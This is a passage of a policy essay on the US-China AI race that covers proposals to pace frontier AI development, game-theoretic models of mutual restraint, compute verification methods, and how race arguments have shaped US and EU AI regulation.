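Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines American legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over AI research completely. He still called a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the US government to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

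The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it the least bad plan they know of. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would have arrived, and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments no longer have to guess what their rivals are building. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. The deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Like the sabotage proposal, Plan A leaves data centres open to attack, so a country that cheated would risk losing them.

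Amodei and Plan A's supporters disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the danger very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

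### Why restraint could be in a state's interest

The usual objection to these plans is that a selfish state would not keep to them. *Against racing to AGI* presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper then argues that these payoffs leave out what racing could do to the winner. The dangers include war, misuse, a sudden loss of control, institutions breaking down one after another under rapid change, and a gradual handover of power to AI without any single disaster. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others.

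Suppose that any racing, by one state or both, creates a chance *p* of a catastrophe worth 0 to both. The payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4(1 − *p*) |
| **A races** | 4(1 − *p*), 0 | 2(1 − *p*), 2(1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 0, this is the original prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is above 25%, racing alone is worth less than the 3 a state gets when both hold back, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same. At 40%, racing alone is worth only 2.4. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because it gets 1.2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game is now a stag hunt, in which both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, but both states do better if they hold back. At 40%, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so too.

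The 25% threshold assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −6, the threshold falls to 10%. The main point of the argument from self-interest is that a government that regards human extinction as much worse than defeat can prefer restraint even when it thinks extinction fairly unlikely. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* require much less trust because the paper assumes very large shared dangers.

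Roussel and colleagues built a model in which one country is ahead. Each country either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They based that figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their model has four possible results:

| | Country in the lead | Country behind |
|---|---|---|
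| **Safe harmony** | Pauses | Pauses |
| **Trust** | Pauses if it expects the other to | Pauses if it expects the other to |
| **Subversion** | Pauses | Races |
| **Preemption** | Races | Races |

Which of these applies depends largely on how much harm the two governments expect from losing control of AI. If both expect enough harm, they pause without needing to trust each other. They race if both expect little, most likely when they are almost level. Subversion is difficult for Washington because a leader that expects to win anyway can give more weight to the risk of disaster, while the country behind sees cutting corners as its only chance. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

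Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium are narrow now, but argue that they are widening as people become more worried. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is useful evidence about voters, but the model depends on what governments believe. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails, and Beijing has been openly dismissive.

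### What China would want in return

Within days of Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry rejected calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to American attempts to contain its economy. They think China's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Xi himself has warned of AI escaping human control, so Beijing may object more to who is proposing the slowdown than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

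Even a government that doubts the danger could be persuaded to accept restraint by an offer or a threat. Suppose China puts *p* at 5% in the payoff table. Racing alone would then be worth 3.8 to China, and mutual restraint would be worth 3. An offer worth more than 0.8, such as access to better chips, would make restraint the better choice, as would a threat that reduced the value of racing by more than 0.8.

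Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to throttle Chinese AI development and offer to stop in exchange for pacing. Their proposal is hard to combine with Amodei's condition. If Washington keeps its export controls whatever China does, it is asking China to slow down and stay behind. If it sells China the chips, it cannot get them back should China start racing again. Rented compute would suit the exchange better because access can be cut off, but Washington restricted it in November.

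Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A pause is more convincing than a speech because a bluffing government would not want to give up months of progress. The drawback is that China would get some of the benefits of a deal before promising anything.

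American limits might also slow China directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason to start with domestic limits, since the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) explains much of China's progress, as some American officials believe, the effect could be large.

Many Americans fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, replies that the main American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, which China would need years to match, while the lead in research is only a few months. Parrack would cap the computing power that companies use for research and let them continue to sell AI. This is reassuring if the two countries' models stay roughly equal in quality.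 If China built AI that rapidly improved itself while American companies limited their research, nine times as many chips running a weaker model might not be enough to keep the US ahead.

### Incumbents and delayed benefits

Critics at home distrust the people proposing the rules. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei's promise that pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage" will not reassure smaller competitors.

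Whether a limit preserves the leaders' advantage depends on its form. A cap on how much each company could improve its models in a year would keep the leaders in front. Under a common ceiling, followers could keep going until they reached it, and the leaders' advantage would shrink, as it does in Plan A. The same is true of countries, so a common ceiling would let China catch up, which would make it easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington. Independent evaluators would help to show that a company was obeying the limit, but someone would still have to set it, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

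Slowing AI development would also lead to more deaths if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using current models during a slowdown, but some patients would die waiting for better ones.

If advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, a one-year delay would give up about 1% of them. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than one percentage point, while a ten-year delay would have to cut it by more than ten. Someone who puts that chance at only 2% could therefore support Amodei's extra year and reject Plan A.

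A slowdown also has to give safety researchers time they can use. Defenders of racing argue that these researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development delays safety research too. Amodei thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models could barely act on their own. He now considers existing models "an almost endless gold mine" for research on what can go wrong.

### What verification could check

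A pacing agreement must first define what it would limit. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has not agreed whether to limit what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or how companies divide that power between research and serving customers. Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, because chips and data centres are physical objects.

| What inspectors could check | What they would learn | What they could miss |
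|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts and locations** | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| **Data-centre power use** | Whether a large site is running | Whether it is training models or serving customers |
| **Training records** | Which models a company trained, and with how many chips | Work that the company left out |
| **Visits and embedded evaluators** | Internal models, safety tests and incidents | Sites they do not know about |

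A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses such methods as a way to enforce export controls. The US government has good reason to want them because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

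Once inspectors have found the chips, they would need to check what the chips are used for. They could take random samples of a data centre's recorded work, repeat them on a machine they trust and compare the results. If the owner had misreported 1% of the work, 300 samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The method fails if some of the work is never recorded, so inspectors would also have to monitor the site's power use and network connections.

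The obvious way to cheat is to run a secret project. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's answer is that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, so a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. This is a good answer while the declared projects are still advancing, but under a complete halt even a slow secret project could overtake them.

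Better software would let a project get the same result with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a project with 1% of today's chips could, after seven years, do what now takes all of them. Inspectors cannot count the ideas behind better software, so any limit on chips would have to become stricter over time.

Little of this equipment is ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes the small group of engineers working on it. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen, so states would give up much less by signing a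 treaty. Money is not the main obstacle, since Plan A's supporters expect the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The proposal for embedded evaluators is further along. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps for other companies. But Beijing can learn little from a team inside an American company unless it trusts that team.

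Researchers from both countries are studying that problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two governments could and could not verify. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation, recommends using the official dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Unlike a slowdown, this would not require either government to give up progress now, and it could show whether the methods worked before anyone's security depended on them.

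### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes well beyond what Amodei wants.

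The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass soon in its present form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban has better prospects because it overlaps with the speed limits Amodei proposes.

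A treaty would face further obstacles in Washington. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes a president can quickly compel companies, reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade. But private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. Chinese negotiators can see these limits, which gives them a reason to doubt an American promise.

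An American law limiting AI development could partly reassure Chinese leaders, since a president cannot repeal it alone. But a ban that took effect regardless of what China did would leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation. Congress could instead write limits that begin only when China adopts matching ones, although these limits would not reduce the danger until then.

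## The race argument in domestic law: does it favour short-term decisions?

Opponents of American limits on AI usually argue that limits would let China win. Officials, company lobbyists and members of both parties have used this argument, and critics say it leads governments to trade long-term safety for short-term speed. The record partly supports the critics. Since 2025 American officials have cited the race when they dropped or shortened safeguards, or tried to stop states from adopting their own. But lobbying or party politics could explain many of these decisions, and rivalry has also led governments to fund research agencies and factories that took years to produce results.

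### What counts as a short-term decision

A decision is short-term if it brings an early gain but a larger later loss, or if it drops a safeguard only because a rival might not adopt it. Suppose a testing rule costs a country 2 units this year in delayed products. Without the rule, there is a 50% chance of a failure in five years that would cost 10 units. The rule avoids an expected loss of 5, so keeping it is worth 5 − 2 = 3. A government that considers only the period before the next election counts the cost of 2 but not the later loss, and repeals the rule.

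Repealing a rule isn't always short-sighted, since the rule may be useless. Supporters of racing can also claim to be thinking ahead. If the winner will dominate the world permanently, as Aschenbrenner expects, the long-term benefit of winning could justify a few years of extra danger. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sums up the racing argument as "win first, tidy up later". One practical test of whether a government intends to tidy up later is whether it says when the safeguard will return, or how large a lead would be enough.

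Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only under three assumptions. Extra speed must produce a lasting lead, regulation must slow innovation a great deal, and the lead must improve security more than the lost safeguards reduce it. If each assumption independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 22%. Abiri challenges the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The evidence against the second is thinner. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also had other government help.

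### Can talk of a race do harm by itself?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But the talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. Working out how to govern AI takes long discussion among many groups, and a government that fears imminent defeat has little patience for it. A rival that hears the talk may also start to compete, creating a real race.

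Verity Harding, who works on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, told Computer Weekly that leaders who believe in a race without a known finish line will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". There is a little evidence that talk of a race affects the other side too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and Chinese participants have reasons to blame Washington.

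*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, April 2026) describes technology companies as power brokers that have used the race to promote their own policies, from military contracts to weaker regulation. Transformer's summary of the research includes examples from well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

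Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic, which has cited the AI race to argue for tighter export controls.

### Biden's order, the Paris speech and the Action Plan

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On that reasoning, the revocation is almost exactly the second kind of short-term decision, in which a government drops a safeguard because a rival might not have one.

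The repeal ended the government's legal right to those reports. Several companies still let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine their models, but they do so voluntarily. The administration gave no date for bringing the requirement back.

However, the race was probably not the main cause of the repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised it, on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump cancelled the order in the same document as 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Sacks was responding to DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on the day of the repeal, so he was defending a decision Trump had already made for other reasons.

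Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and cautioned allies against working with them. His case against regulation there was mainly about jobs and growth. Elsewhere, Arbel and Tokson report, he made the link to China more directly, saying that if the United States paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

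The Action Plan put the race at the centre of federal policy. The administration promised to remove barriers to innovation, and to discourage state regulation by considering it when awarding federal money. It also told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risks. Ideology explains those deletions better than the race does, because they would not help anyone compete with China. Other parts of the plan have longer-term aims, such as its support for research on how AI models work and for better methods of testing them. So an administration that believes in a race can still fund safety research, at least when the research doesn't slow AI development.

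Arbel and Tokson worry most that a race rewards speed over caution and so makes AI less safe. They also object that proponents of the race argument treat a lead as so valuable that there is no need to compare a rule's costs with its benefits. Governments normally make that comparison for medicines, coal power stations or cars.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so US states have written their own. Federal politicians have tried repeatedly since 2025 to override those laws. The table compares three of these attempts.

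| Attempt | Effect on the states | What the public would get in return | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House budget bill, May 2025** | No enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Nothing | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| **Trump's executive order, December 2025** | Federal lawsuits and the loss of some federal grants | A call for Congress to write a national law | Privacy groups have opposed it |
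| **Bipartisan House draft, June 2026** | A three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of four leading companies twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

AI companies had asked the federal government to limit state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state bills could weaken the economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and supporters of a ten-year ban on such state laws advertised it with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

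The ten-year ban on state AI laws is the clearest short-term decision in this history, although it never became law. Companies would have saved money at once, while the public would have gone without state protection until 2035, and nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. The American lead that the ban was meant to protect was a few months. There was a reasonable argument for a single set of rules, since a small company can't easily follow fifty different ones, but the House offered no national rules to replace the state laws.

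The 2026 draft does better on this measure because its freeze on state laws would end after three years and the companies would be audited in the meantime. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The audits would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

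A president has less power than Congress to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every attempt to do so since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant could still make a state legislature hesitate.

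### From 90 days of testing to 30

The best evidence that the race argument changes decisions comes from May 2026. An early version of Trump's order on voluntary testing would have given the government 90 days with powerful new models before their release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that gave the government 30 days, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

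The president, his party and the companies were the same throughout those two weeks, which makes this a better test than the repeal of Biden's order. Lobbyists may still have persuaded Trump, but if so, they seem to have used the race argument. The change gave government testers two months less with each model.

Trump's worry had some basis. If China is eight months behind, as the Commerce Department estimated for one leading Chinese model, a 90-day wait uses up more than a third of the lead and a 30-day wait about an eighth. That is true only if development stops while officials run their tests. A company can work on its next model in the meantime, and it can give the government access while it is still doing its own tests. The wait would then delay sales much more than research.

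### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

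The Commission's main reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. It also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and earlier in 2025 it had committed to making Europe a global leader in AI. Abiri adds that Washington was pressing its allies to deregulate.

This delay is weaker evidence against the race argument than the American cases are. Companies can't follow a standard that nobody has written. The Commission also set new dates, so it passes the test of saying when the safeguard will return. The delay harms people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan before then. Rules for general-purpose models, the kind at the centre of the supposed race, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

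### What rivalry has built

Rivalry has also made governments think further ahead. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States founded the space agency NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later paid for the forerunner of the internet. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages, even though school pupils would take many years to become working engineers.

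The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a more recent example. Members of both parties voted for about $52 billion to support the chip industry, with $39 billion for factories and most of the rest for research. Fear of China and of a chip shortage helped the act pass. Advanced chip factories take years to build, so few of the politicians who voted for the money could expect to see one open before the next election.

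A race can lead to restraint. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the space race with helping to bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which declared space the "province of all mankind" and banned nuclear weapons in orbit. But the treaty came ten years after Sputnik, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments.

Most of these examples are investments in capability. A government in a race has a reason to build a laboratory or factory that will help it win, even if the benefit is ten years away. It has less reason to keep a rule that might slow it down this year, even if the rule would prevent a disaster within the same ten years. So the race argument encourages long-term spending on strength and discourages long-term precautions, but it doesn't shorten a government's horizon in general. Sputnik had both effects, since the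 alarm that produced NASA also produced the mistaken belief in a missile gap and a larger nuclear arsenal than American leaders later thought necessary.

Public investment can also serve short-term interests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a shift from deregulation to industrial policy and calls the idea of a race with China a critical asset for American AI companies, because it brings them government support. Public funding for a data centre that opens in five years may be a long-term investment for the country, or mainly a subsidy for the centre's owner.

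### Rules written during the race

China has regulated AI throughout the supposed race. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and calls them the world's most burdensome. Since 2023, developers have had to register public-facing generative models and test them on thousands of questions about sensitive political and social topics. A model must answer at least 90% "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet by early 2025 the best Chinese models could compete with American ones.

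Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused this success. He gives more credit to China's researchers and engineers, and to rules that the government introduced one problem at a time and revised often. But the Chinese case is strong evidence against the claim that a country must choose between regulating and competing. Such rules may hold back a country less when it is catching up, since it can learn from the leader. American companies have also since regained some of their advantage.

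Abiri reads the same history differently. An early draft of China's 2023 rules would have required every service to have a licence and everything it produced to be accurate. The government dropped both requirements from the final version, which Reuters called "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because officials there don't debate their drafts in public.

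The two accounts are compatible, because Beijing gave up some requirements that would have slowed its companies but kept the political controls that matter most to the Communist Party. Its more recent rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content, psychological harm and job losses. So a safeguard can survive competition if leaders care enough about what it protects.

American states have also passed safety laws despite the race argument. In 2024 a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires large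 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the research centre CERRE, describes these state laws as broadly consistent with Biden's approach, while the federal government was moving away from that approach and citing the race as a reason.

### Other explanations for the same decisions

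Lobbying, ideology and elections would all have led to some of these decisions without any talk of China.

| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **The race argument** | Trump cited the American lead when he cancelled the testing order | Two presidents used it to support opposite policies on chips |
| **Lobbying** | OpenAI and Google asked for federal limits on state laws before the Action Plan | The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year ban |
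| **Ideology** | The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order | Republicans joined that vote, and leading Democrats also talk of a race |
| **Elections** | New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders at once | Most voters seem to want stricter rules |

The race argument has been used to support opposing policies on chip exports. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping chips from China, while the Trump administration has used it to justify selling China some chips so that the world runs on American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that many national security experts were angry about the resumption of chip sales, although the Action Plan carried the tagline "Winning the Race". Officials in both administrations wanted to win, so their policies must have differed for another reason, such as what they thought winning meant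 or which companies they listened to.

The race argument can still matter when lobbyists use it for their own ends. A company that wants a weaker rule needs a reason that politicians can repeat in public, and Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Without the race argument, companies would argue from jobs or costs, so its effect is how much more often they succeed with it than they would without it. Nobody has measured this difference, but the 2026 testing order suggests it is sometimes large, and the Senate's vote suggests it is sometimes too small to matter.

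Elections may now push towards more regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### What surveys can show

An experiment could separate the effect of the race argument from that of these other causes. Researchers would tell some participants, chosen at random, that the United States is in a race with China, and then ask all participants about safety rules. No published study seems to have done this.

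The closest evidence is a survey experiment on about 2,000 Americans, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2019 and described in its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read a short introduction, and some also read one of three news articles. The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave a similar warning with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

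Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China, which is closest to the race argument, changed little. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that belief. The result therefore doesn't show that the race argument fails to persuade people. The experiment also included no question about safety rules. Even for the Musk article the evidence is modest, because testing three articles on two questions gave six comparisons, and only one had a clear result.

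Opinion polls are better at measuring what people want than what changes their minds. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result, but a coalition of artists that campaigns for AI rules had paid for that poll. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes instead that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race. The results are compatible, because RAND asked people how important it was for the United States to lead, while Change Research asked them to choose between leading and stricter rules.

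*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also made people in seven countries, including the United States and China, choose among possible AI rules with randomly varied features. In every country people favoured safety over innovation, and on average they preferred international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in China and the United States, the two countries said to be in an AI race.

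If the race argument does lead governments to favour short-term decisions, it probably does so by influencing officials more than voters. Researchers could test the effect on officials by giving congressional staff the same draft safety law with and without a paragraph about China, and asking how long a testing period they would accept.
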